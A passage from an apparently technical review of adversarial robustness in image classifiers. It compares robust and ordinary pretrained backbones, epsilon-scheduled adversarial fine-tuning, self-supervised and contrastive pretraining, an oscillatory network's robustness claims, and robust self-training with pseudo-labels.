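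Robust backbones did much better when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or was limited to the last layer. They took the first three places in both cases by Borda score. By sum score they still came first in both, but ordinary backbones took some of the other places. For example, Swin-base, an attention-based network that combines information from different patches of the image, came second after five epochs and third when only the last layer was tuned.

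The linear-layer ranking also shows how misleading Borda can be here. EfficientNet-B0, a small ordinary network, came tenth with TRADES, one place above Swin-base, even though its sum score was 0.54 and Swin-base's was 8.00. A model that gave the same answer for every image would score about 0.55, since it would be right on one image in 100 for aircraft, one in 21 for land use, and so on. No attack can change that model's answer, so if attacks push most of the ordinary backbones to zero, this useless model repeatedly ranks above them.

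The two protocols that use less compute also gave poor absolute results. The best sum was 7.73 after five epochs (an average accuracy of 26%) and 9.13 when only a linear layer was trained (30%). The best five-epoch score is 61% lower than the 50-epoch winner's, which is about 2.6 times as high. (*A Guide to Robust Generalization* mistakenly puts the winner 61% higher.) Training only a linear layer is still useful as a low-compute trial, because it predicted better than the five-epoch protocol which combinations would do well when the whole network was trained for 50 epochs, especially with TRADES.

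### What the ninth place means

The ninth place is weaker evidence against robust pretraining than it seems, because all five robust backbones in the benchmark were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, while the winner was pretrained on the 22,000-class version. With the same architecture and the same 1,000 classes, the robust and ordinary backbones finished ninth and tenth. Pretraining on the larger dataset made a much bigger difference, raising the sum for ordinary ConvNeXt-base from 16.42 to 19.79.

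Other architectures allow the same matched comparison. These are average accuracies over the 30 measurements, obtained by dividing the sum scores by 30, for TRADES with 50 epochs:

| Architecture | Ordinary pretraining | Robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-small | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ViT-base | 41.7% | 30.9% |

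Robust pretraining helped DeiT-small a lot and hurt ViT-base a lot, though both are attention-based. Different groups pretrained the ordinary and robust versions with different recipes, so the versions differ in more than the attack, which could explain some of the variation in the results. It's hard to find a general rule in these five pairs.

The results were clearer for the choice of loss, as all of the top ten combinations used TRADES. With the winning backbone, replacing TRADES with ordinary adversarial training lowered the sum from 19.79 to 15.99. For attention-based networks, however, the two losses did about equally well on average. The benchmark fixed the TRADES weight $\beta$ at 1, a fairly low value that favours clean accuracy, which the sum score also counts.

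*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that a robust backbone does best if fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining. On five of the six datasets, the best result from a robust backbone came from switching losses. But all five robust backbones were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant switching to TRADES, which did better overall. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gain came from switching losses or from using TRADES.

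### How a fixed budget delays learning

Adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary backbone can also fail almost completely. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Swin-base to recognise 100 types of aircraft, using ordinary adversarial training for 50 epochs at 4/255. The fine-tuned model classified 7.7% of clean images and 4.8% of attacked ones correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

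They tried perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255 on two backbones and five datasets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. The drop was largest on datasets whose classes look much alike, such as aircraft, and smallest on Caltech256, a varied collection of everyday objects.

The accuracy curves during training suggest a reason. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch because the backbone already has features that separate the new classes. With attacks at 4/255, the rise began around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft, when much of the 50-epoch training was already over. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay as the time until validation accuracy passed 5%, and found that its correlation with the loss of final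 accuracy was above 90%.

An ordinary backbone is easy to attack because small changes in the image can greatly alter its features. A new classification layer then has to learn from features that the attack has distorted. In one run, with Swin-base on cars, the loss on attacked images barely fell during the first 20 epochs, and the loss on clean images stayed nearly equal to it. One would expect this from a network that responds very little to its input, which makes it hard to attack but also means it hasn't learned the task.

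Ngnawé and colleagues attribute the poor result to the delay, and their strongest evidence is that removing the delay fixes most of the problem. They don't claim to have proved that the delay is the cause, and they leave open whether something else contributes.

### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and brings in the attack later. If $\epsilon_g$ is the target budget, the budget at epoch $t$ is

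$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \epsilon_g \, \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \epsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

They set $T_1$ to 12 and $T_2$ to 37, so the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. With a target of 4/255, the budget reaches about 1.3/255 at epoch 20 and 2.9/255 at epoch 30, and the last 13 epochs use the full 4/255. They took both settings from the runs with Swin-base on aircraft and kept them for every other backbone and dataset.

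On the aircraft dataset, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy, measured with ten steps of APGD, from 4.8% to 32.0%. Robust accuracy was only slightly lower under AutoAttack, at 3.3% and 31.4%, so this gain isn't due to a weak attack. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only one backbone and two datasets because it took at least four hours per model, compared with five minutes or less for APGD.

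Across six ordinary backbones and five datasets, the schedule raised clean accuracy over a fixed budget in all 30 combinations at both 4/255 and 8/255. It raised robust accuracy in 21 combinations at 4/255 and in 27 at 8/255. The learning rate and weight decay were tuned only on the fixed-budget version, which if anything favours that version.

The details of the schedule matter a good deal, as these results for Swin-base on cars at 4/255 show:

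| Attack begins after epoch | Full budget from epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 37 (standard setting) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Jumping from no attack to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and it never recovered. Raising the budget slowly from the start worked nearly as well as the standard setting, while starting too late left the network too little time to become robust. Starting at epoch 5 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the standard setting but 3.6 points less clean accuracy, so the standard setting wasn't the best one here. Someone with a new dataset would need to choose the epochs using validation images.

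Drawing the budget at random between zero and the target in each epoch was much less effective than raising it gradually. With random budgets, Swin-base reached only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on aircraft. Half of the random budgets are above half the target, so the network is likely to train on large ones before it has learned the task.

All of these experiments used ordinary adversarial training. The delay might affect TRADES less, because its first term rewards correct answers on clean images from the start. This idea would fit TRADES's lead in the benchmark of 40 backbones, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test it.

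### Expected robustness, and a case where the schedule hurts

On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, the schedule raised ViT-base's clean accuracy from 56.40% to 70.69% but lowered its robust accuracy at the full budget of 4/255 from 19.97% to 15.69%. The same happened with Swin-base, ConvNeXt-base and ResNet-50 on this dataset. Training with a fixed budget had not failed badly in these cases, so the schedule had less to improve, and the network spent fewer epochs training at the full budget.

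Ngnawé and colleagues still count this as an improvement, by a measure they call expected robustness. It is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_g} \int_0^{\epsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon \, d\epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon$ is the accuracy under attack with budget $\epsilon$. In practice they measure it at every whole step and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, this gives

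$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A_0}{2} + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + \frac{A_4}{2}\right)$$

where $A_k$ is the accuracy at $k$/255. Clean accuracy and accuracy at the full budget each have a weight of one eighth, and the three budgets in between make up the rest.

For ViT-base on dogs, expected robustness rose from 36.93% to 41.62%. The formula implies that average accuracy at attack strengths of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 rose from about 36.5% to 41.1%. The scheduled model is therefore better against weak attacks but worse against the strongest one allowed.

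Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the attacker. The average treats the budget as random, which could suit a system that mostly receives clean or lightly disturbed images. But an attacker who can change each colour value by 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, and against that attacker the fixed budget is 4.3 points better on dogs. Expected robustness can also be high mostly because clean accuracy is high, so it is best read alongside the robust accuracy at the full budget.

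### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

Before these experiments, most work on adversarial fine-tuning assumed a robust backbone. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, Ziquan Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness". Liu's group had developed a fine-tuning method called TWINS but did not apply it to ordinary backbones. TWINS runs two networks with shared weights, one of which keeps the image statistics from pretraining while the other tracks those of the new task.

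In 2024, Hua and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method, RoLi. It first trains only the classification layer on attacked images, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tunes the whole network. With an ordinary backbone, the first stage fails badly because a linear layer can only reweight the features it receives, and no weighting will help if an attack can change all of them. Fine-tuning then starts from a poor initialization.

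These results, and the failure of ordinary pretraining in Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, mostly come from methods that need an already robust backbone or give it little time to become robust. The 50-epoch results show that fine-tuning itself can supply robustness, so robust pretraining isn't strictly necessary. In one case, on cars, an ordinary ConvNeXt-base pretrained on images and captions reached 74.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 with the 50-epoch schedule, while the robust ConvNeXt-base reached 68.4% with a fixed budget.

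It is still a large advantage in most of the direct comparisons. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 in the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, with the schedule for ordinary backbones and a fixed budget for robust ones:

| Architecture | Aircraft, ordinary | Aircraft, robust | Cars, ordinary | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 13.2% | 43.3% | 19.1% | 49.3% |
| Swin-base | 32.0% | 56.5% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
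| ConvNeXt-base | 38.0% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1% | 41.8% | 19.3% | 45.8% |

The robust backbone gives higher robust accuracy in all eight pairs, by 11 to 31 points. For Swin-base on aircraft, this gain doesn't reduce clean accuracy, which is 73.8% with the ordinary backbone and 74.0% with the robust one. The ordinary ConvNeXt-base is behind even though it had the advantage of pretraining on 22,000 classes.

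This seems to conflict with the matched pairs in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, where robust pretraining gave no consistent benefit. The two studies used different robust backbones, and the benchmark's pairs used the TRADES loss. The benchmark also averaged over clean images, common faults and three norms, while the table above covers only the l-infinity attack at the budget used in training. Robust pretraining may help mostly against that kind of attack. Settling this would require fine-tuning the same robust and ordinary backbones with both losses, with and without the schedule, and reporting each attack separately.

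For now, if a robust backbone of the right size exists, it is better to fine-tune it with a fixed budget. Gradually raising the budget for the robust Swin-base increased clean accuracy on aircraft from 74.0% to 77.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 56.5% to 49.9%. If only ordinary backbones are available, it makes sense to choose one with a large pretraining dataset, train it for tens of epochs, and use either TRADES or a gradually rising budget. Ordinary backbones are usually the only option for small networks, since *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found no robust backbones with fewer than 10 million weights.

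### Could a robust backbone make adversarial fine-tuning unnecessary?

Robust pretraining takes a lot of compute, but each backbone needs it only once. It would be even more useful if the backbone could then take on new tasks robustly with no further adversarial training. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, proved that this is possible for a very simple model, a transformer (an attention-based network) with a single layer. The model learns in context, so it receives a few labelled examples together with the image to classify, and its weights don't change. The attacker can change only that image, and the examples stay clean.

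Each of their pretraining tasks has $d$ coordinates and two classes, +1 and −1. One coordinate always equals the label, and it is a different coordinate in each task. The others have the same sign as the label, but their sizes are spread evenly between 0 and a small number $\lambda$. The strong coordinate stands for a feature like an object's shape, and the weak ones stand for faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice.

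Suppose $d$ is 20 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A classifier that adds up all the coordinates gets an average total of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 in the right direction. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ removes $20\epsilon$, so a shift of about 0.098, less than a tenth of the strong coordinate, reduces that total to zero. Kumano and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining turns their transformer into exactly this classifier. The labelled examples only multiply the total by a positive number, so they never affect the prediction.

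Adversarial pretraining produces different weights. Given many examples, the transformer now multiplies each coordinate by roughly its average agreement with the label in those examples, which is 1 for the strong coordinate and 0.05 for each weak one. The total in the right direction becomes 1 + 19 × 0.05², or about 1.05. The attacker can remove only (1 + 19 × 0.05)$\epsilon$ = 1.95$\epsilon$, so it needs a shift of about 0.54. The weights are the same for every task, but the transformer uses the examples to determine which coordinate to rely on, so it can also handle tasks it has never seen.

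The same squaring appears in their general result, where a new task can have several strong features of size $\alpha$ and weak ones of size $\beta$, and the attacker's budget is about $\beta$. Ignoring constants, the ordinary transformer becomes vulnerable when there are more than $\alpha/\beta$ weak features for each strong one, while the adversarially pretrained transformer stays robust up to $(\alpha/\beta)^2$ weak features per strong one. With $\alpha$ = 160/255 and $\beta$ = 8/255, those limits are 20 and 400.

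The proof also has a failure case, in which the pretraining budget is so large that the best weights are all zero and the transformer gives no answer to any input. With very many weak coordinates, a budget of about $\lambda/2$ is enough. Adversarial pretraining can also reduce clean accuracy. If the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones are always right, the robust transformer can make errors by relying on the strong feature where the ordinary transformer would be correct. It also needs more labelled examples to match the ordinary transformer's clean accuracy.

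None of this carries over directly to a backbone such as Swin-base, which has many layers and uses softmax attention, a nonlinear step the proof leaves out. Real images also don't divide neatly into strong and weak features. Kumano and colleagues tested their transformer on pairs of classes from real datasets. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget, robust accuracy rose from 21% to 34%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

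## Pretraining with self-supervised tasks

A self-supervised task takes its answers from the images themselves. For example, a program can turn a photograph by 90 degrees and train a network to recognise the rotation. This needs no human labels, so it offers a way to learn more from images that researchers already have. They have combined such tasks with adversarial training in three ways:

- adding the task as an extra loss during adversarial training
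- pretraining on the task with clean images, then fine-tuning adversarially
- pretraining on the task with images altered to make the network fail it, then fine-tuning adversarially

Each of these has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 6 points in at least one study. However, the gains overlap, and pretraining on attacked images takes much more computation than pretraining on clean ones without having shown a clear advantage.

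### Predicting rotations during adversarial training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a rotation task to adversarial training. (This is a different paper from the ImageNet pretraining study by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika.) They gave the classifier a second output layer, which reads the same features as the first and predicts whether the image is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For an attacked image $x'$ with label $y$, the total loss is

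$$L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r} L_{\text{rot}}(R_r(x'), r)$$

where $R_r$ turns the image by $r$ degrees. A network that gives all four rotations equal probability has a rotation loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With the weight of 0.5, this adds 0.69 to the total, the same as halving the probability of the correct class. During training, the attack tried to raise both losses. In testing, it targeted only the classifier.

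The task may help because it depends on shape. A network can often recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, but the stripes don't show whether the zebra is upside down.

Adversarial training alone gave 84.2% clean accuracy and 44.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Adding the rotation loss raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points to 83.5%. An attack with 100 smaller steps gave the same robust accuracies.

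Adding rotations to TRADES gained only 1.22 points. The best TRADES model with rotations was 7.79 points above ordinary adversarial training, so TRADES alone must have been about 6.6 points above it. If the gains from TRADES and rotations were independent, together they would have come to about 12 points, so the two methods seem to fix much the same problem. That problem may be overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described a year later. An extra task could make a network overfit more slowly. If so, stopping training early might recover some of the same points without the extra task.

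### Where the extra loss stops helping

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, compared several ways of adding the rotation task. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on attacked CIFAR-10 images and gave it a rotated copy of each image for the extra task. In one version, the rotated copies stayed clean. In another, PGD altered them too, to increase only the classification loss, and in a third, to increase the classification and rotation losses together.

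They trained one set of networks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and another with an l2 budget of 0.5, and tested each against 20-step PGD at a range of budgets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test budget | No rotation task | Clean copies | Attack on classification | Attack on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, none | 85.46 | 86.59 | 86.24 | 84.61 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 66.98 | 68.71 | 68.96 | 68.61 |
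| l-infinity, 8/255 | 44.69 | 44.51 | 45.77 | 48.11 |
| l-infinity, 10/255 | 34.60 | 33.89 | 35.54 | 38.76 |
| l2, none | 88.98 | 90.57 | 90.20 | 89.07 |
| l2, 0.25 | 78.52 | 78.78 | 80.31 | 79.77 |
| l2, 0.5 | 64.46 | 62.17 | 66.18 | 66.15 |
| l2, 1.0 | 34.05 | 28.80 | 34.91 | 36.55 |
| l2, 2.0 | 8.13 | 4.09 | 6.28 | 7.50 |

When the rotation task uses clean copies, it helps on unaltered images and against weak attacks, but the benefit is gone by the time the test budget reaches the training budget. For l-infinity attacks, it disappears between budgets of 7/255 and 8/255, and for l2 attacks, between 0.25 and 0.5. Kucer and colleagues also found that a larger weight on the rotation loss worsens the drop at large budgets.

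Attacking both tasks gives the best robust accuracy at the l-infinity training budget, 3.4 points above the baseline, and the gain persists at 10/255. In l2, the gain at the training budget is only 1.7 points. At a budget of 2.0, four times the training budget, all three versions are below the baseline, although few images are classified correctly under an attack that strong.

The two studies differ on whether the attack needs to target the rotation loss. Hendrycks and colleagues found this optional and attributed most of their gain to the extra loss itself. In Kucer and colleagues' tests, attacking only the classification loss gave a gain of 1.1 points at 8/255, about a third of the gain from attacking both. One difference in set-up that could matter is that Hendrycks and colleagues turned every attacked image in all four directions, while Kucer and colleagues gave each image one random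 rotation.

Rotation isn't essential. When Kucer and colleagues replaced it with a jigsaw puzzle, in which the network has to identify how the pieces of an image have been shuffled, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 47.57%, only half a point lower.

### Pretraining on clean or attacked images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, moved the self-supervised task into a separate stage before classification. In their main experiments, both stages used the CIFAR-10 training images, so pretraining added no data. They worked in four steps:

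1. Choose a task. They tried rotation, jigsaw and Selfie, which hides patches of an image and asks the network which patch belongs in each gap.
2. Pretrain a network on this task, using either clean or attacked images. For rotation, ten steps of PGD alter each image to make the network misjudge how far it is turned, and the network then learns the right answer on the altered image.
3. Copy the first three blocks of layers into a new classifier and give the remaining layers random weights.
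4. Fine-tune the classifier with class labels for up to 100 epochs. This can again use clean or attacked images, and it can change the whole network or only the new layers.

The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, for each pretraining task.

| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | Attacked images, whole network | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
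| Clean | Attacked images, whole network | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Attacked | Clean images, new layers only | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Attacked | Attacked images, new layers only | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Attacked | Clean images, whole network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Attacked | Attacked images, whole network | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning contributes most of the robustness. It reaches 47.22% without pretraining, and pretraining adds at most 3.83 points. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images removes all the robustness gained from adversarial pretraining.

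Chen and colleagues also credit adversarial pretraining with improving the final result, but their results don't show that the attacks caused the improvement. Averaged over the three tasks, pretraining on clean images gave 50.8% and pretraining on attacked images gave 50.4%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each result is about 0.5 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The 3.83-point gain came from pretraining with Selfie on attacked images, but Selfie on clean images gained 3.2 points. Pretraining with random noise instead of attacks gave 50.23% for Selfie and 51.25% for rotation.

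The ImageNet study by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found that pretraining without attacks did not give substantial robustness. But that study fine-tuned for only five epochs, while Chen and colleagues allowed 100. This fits the pattern among public backbones, where the robust ones had their clearest advantage when fine-tuning was short.

### How much of the gain is early stopping?

Pretraining also seemed to roughly halve fine-tuning time, from 99 epochs for the baseline to between 45 and 60 for the pretrained networks. This held for both clean and attacked pretraining. These counts exclude the pretraining itself.

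Some of the 3- to 4-point gain in robustness may come from stopping earlier rather than from pretraining. Chen and colleagues used clean accuracy to choose which saved version of each network to report. They cut the learning rate at epochs 30 and 50, and Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaks shortly after the first cut and then falls. A baseline saved at epoch 99 had far longer to overfit than a pretrained network saved at epoch 46. Choosing every version by its robust accuracy on validation images would be a fairer test.

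The gain was also smaller when Kucer and colleagues tried rotation pretraining on their ResNet-18. Adversarial training from random weights gave 44.01% robust accuracy at 8/255. Starting from a network pretrained with l-infinity attacks gave 43.70%, and with l2 attacks 45.91%. When they also used the rotation task during adversarial training, both kinds of pretraining slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 48.11% to 47.16% and 47.37%. Pretraining on the rotation task seems to add nothing when the network also learns that task during adversarial training.

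Chen and colleagues compared their rotation pretraining with the rotation loss of Hendrycks and colleagues. With pretraining, clean accuracy was 1.97 points higher and robust accuracy under PGD was 0.74 points lower. The pretrained network did 1.0 to 6.5 points better against twelve kinds of attack that neither network had trained on.

Enlarging the set of pretraining images, which need no labels, added little robustness in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Raising the number of images from 30,000 to 150,000 increased robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning from 49.64% to 50.61%.

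All of these comparisons used PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The extra output layers are not used for classification, so the finished networks are ordinary static models and AutoAttack would be a suitable test. If it lowered the accuracy of the baseline and the pretrained network by similar amounts, the gains would stay about the same.

### Combining several tasks

Classifiers pretrained on different tasks have partly different weaknesses. Attacks computed on Chen and colleagues' Selfie-pretrained classifier fooled it on 48.95% of test images, but fooled the rotation and jigsaw versions on only about 39%. The images that fooled those two versions were also partly different.

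Chen and colleagues used this in two ways. One was to pretrain a single network on all three tasks at once, with a separate attack for each task. They added a term to the loss to make the tasks' input gradients point in different directions, so that a change that harms one task is less likely to harm the others. For two tasks, this term reduces to

$$\log(1 - \cos^2 \phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between their gradients. It has its maximum of 0 when the gradients are at right angles, and at 30 degrees it is −1.39. After fine-tuning, the network reached 52.22% robust accuracy, compared with 49.53% without the extra term and 51.05% for the best single task. Its clean accuracy was 83.00%, about 3 points lower than that of the Selfie network.

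The other way was to fine-tune three separate networks, one for each pretraining task, and average their predictions. This gave 86.04% clean accuracy and 54.64% robust accuracy, the best result in the study, but it requires running three networks on each image. Averaging may help even without pretraining, so the gain over a single network could come partly from averaging. The proper baseline is an average of three adversarially trained networks that started from random weights.

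### Attacking a contrastive task

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell each image apart from all the others. A program makes two versions of every image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and the network turns each version into a list of numbers, $z$. The loss is small if the two versions of one image give similar lists and different images give dissimilar ones:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_1, z_2)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_1, z_2)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(z_1, z_k)/\tau}}$$

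Here $s$ is a similarity between −1 and 1, $z_1$ and $z_2$ come from the same image, and each $z_k$ comes from a different image. The constant $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Adversarial contrastive learning adds an attacker, who changes one version within the budget to make this loss as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x_1 + \delta,\, x_2)\Big]$$

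Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, and two other images each have a similarity of 0.1 to the first version. The loss is then 0.34. If an attack lowers the similarity between the two versions to 0.3 and raises that of one other image to 0.5, the loss becomes 1.15, and the first version is now more similar to a different image than to its true partner. Training on such cases pushes the network to keep an image's features stable under attack, without class labels.

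ACL, from *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020), is one such method, as are RoCL, AdvCL and DynACL. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (2020) treats the attack as another way of altering an image, like cropping or recolouring. Pretraining still takes a lot of computation because the attacks have to be computed.

Researchers can test a contrastive backbone by linear probing, which freezes it and trains only a linear classification layer on top, or by fine-tuning the whole network adversarially. A gain in one test may not carry over to the other. Chen and colleagues found a large difference in a similar comparison, although their pretraining tasks weren't contrastive and they trained several new layers rather than one. With the pretrained layers frozen, adversarial fine-tuning gave between 32.59% and 45.10%, depending on the task. Fine-tuning the whole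 network gave between 49.61% and 51.05%. A better backbone can therefore matter a lot when full adversarial fine-tuning isn't feasible, but make hardly any difference when it is.

### An oscillatory network that trains only on clean images

In all the experiments above, robustness depended on adversarial training at some stage. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) claim 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that never trains on attacked images. The two best adversarially trained models they cite reach 73.71% and 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, and the first took about 360 times as much computation to train as their network.

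The network uses a design called AKOrN, which Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced. Its units are oscillators, each of which is an arrow of length 1 that turns over time. The design generalises the Kuramoto model from physics, in which the angle $\theta_i$ of an oscillator changes at the rate

$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

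where $\omega_i$ is its natural speed and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to oscillator $j$. If the strength is 1, a neighbour 30 degrees ahead pulls the oscillator forward with a force of 0.5, and another neighbour 30 degrees behind cancels that pull. In AKOrN, the image adds a further pull, and the network learns the connections. Habibi and colleagues suggest that when an attack disturbs some of the oscillators, their neighbours pull them back. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel at once, though, so it may disturb the neighbours too.

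Habibi and colleagues first pretrain this network for 400 epochs with a self-supervised method called X-PhiNet, in which the network predicts its own features for one altered version of an image from those of another. They then train it on clean, labelled images for another 400 epochs. Their comparison separates the two ingredients:

| Network | Self-supervised pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
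|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | No | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN | Yes | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Pretraining does not improve the robustness of the ordinary network, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments without adversarial training. It appears to add 11.65 points to the robustness of AKOrN.

The oscillators start in random directions each time the network classifies an image, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for random defences and averaged the gradients over 20 draws (EOT). They ran two forms of APGD this way and Square Attack separately. The 76.63% is an average over five separately trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

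Habibi and colleagues lowered their network's accuracy further, to 70.59%, with a simpler attack that transferred PGD perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. A transfer attack has no access to the defended network and should normally be weaker than a direct one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, transferred attacks had a success rate about 10 percentage points lower than direct attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also assumes that transfer attacks are weaker, except when gradients are unreliable. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of attacks on an object detector, calls a transfer attack that beats the direct one the primary sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues' transfer attack was also stronger than direct PGD in l2 at a budget of 0.5, lowering accuracy to 78.52% rather than 82.11%.

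Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure further. As evidence against gradient masking, they note that more PGD steps keep lowering accuracy and that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is weaker than AutoAttack. These checks are useful, but they don't explain why attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 work better than attacks that use the network's own gradients. On the evidence so far, 70.59% is the better upper bound. For AKOrN without pretraining, the direct attack is stronger, with accuracy of 64.98% compared with 67.05% under transfer. Using the strongest attack on each network therefore reduces the gain from pretraining from 11.65 points to 5.6.

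Correcting the flaw that Liu and colleagues found in AutoAttack's version for random defences could lower the network's robust accuracy further.

The results also depend heavily on small changes to the design. When Habibi and colleagues let the arrows turn in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Miyato and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 64.9% to 0.1%, when they removed a projection that affects only the size of each oscillator's step. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two dimensions force the oscillators to align so closely that an attack can't move them separately. The two-dimensional network may also mainly make its gradients hard to follow. Running the same transfer attack on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, because the attack doesn't rely on either version's gradients.

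Training may also be unstable. Habibi and colleagues list two runs with identical settings, one with 75.85% robust accuracy and the other with 30.13%. But their five main networks vary little, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the two runs may differ in an unlisted setting.

No independent group seems to have published a test of the network yet. A good first test would use a version that Habibi and colleagues trained without random starting directions, for which they report 76.81%. This version always gives the same output for a given image, so all four attacks in standard AutoAttack apply to it directly. An evaluator could combine them with transfer attacks and count the worst result on each image.

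## Adding unlabelled and generated images

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pretraining on five times as many images raised robust accuracy by only about one point. Extra images help much more when they are used in adversarial training itself. Adversarial training needs far more examples than ordinary training, and two groups showed in 2019 that most of the additional examples don't need human labels. Later work replaced collected images with generated ones, which can number in the hundreds of millions.

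### Robust self-training

Self-training is an old way of using unlabelled data. A model trained on the labelled examples labels the rest, and a new model then trains on everything. Carmon and colleagues adapted it for robustness:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attacks.
2. Let it assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

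The last step minimises

$$\sum_{i} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w \sum_{j} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$$

where the first sum covers the labelled images, the second covers the pseudo-labelled ones, and $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the TRADES loss. A weight $w$ below 1 reduces the influence of images whose labels are less reliable.

The first classifier doesn't need to be robust, because it only labels unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labels about 96% of such images correctly, compared with only 85% for a TRADES network. But the attacks in the third step are essential. When Carmon and colleagues trained the final network on the same images without attacks, its clean accuracy was 96.4% and its robust accuracy was 0%.

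The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of the collection shows other things. A classifier trained on eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else, scored the images, and the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten were kept.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm

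Carmon and colleagues proved that this procedure works in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues. In that problem, the two classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the learner estimates $\mu$ by multiplying each noisy point by its label and averaging.

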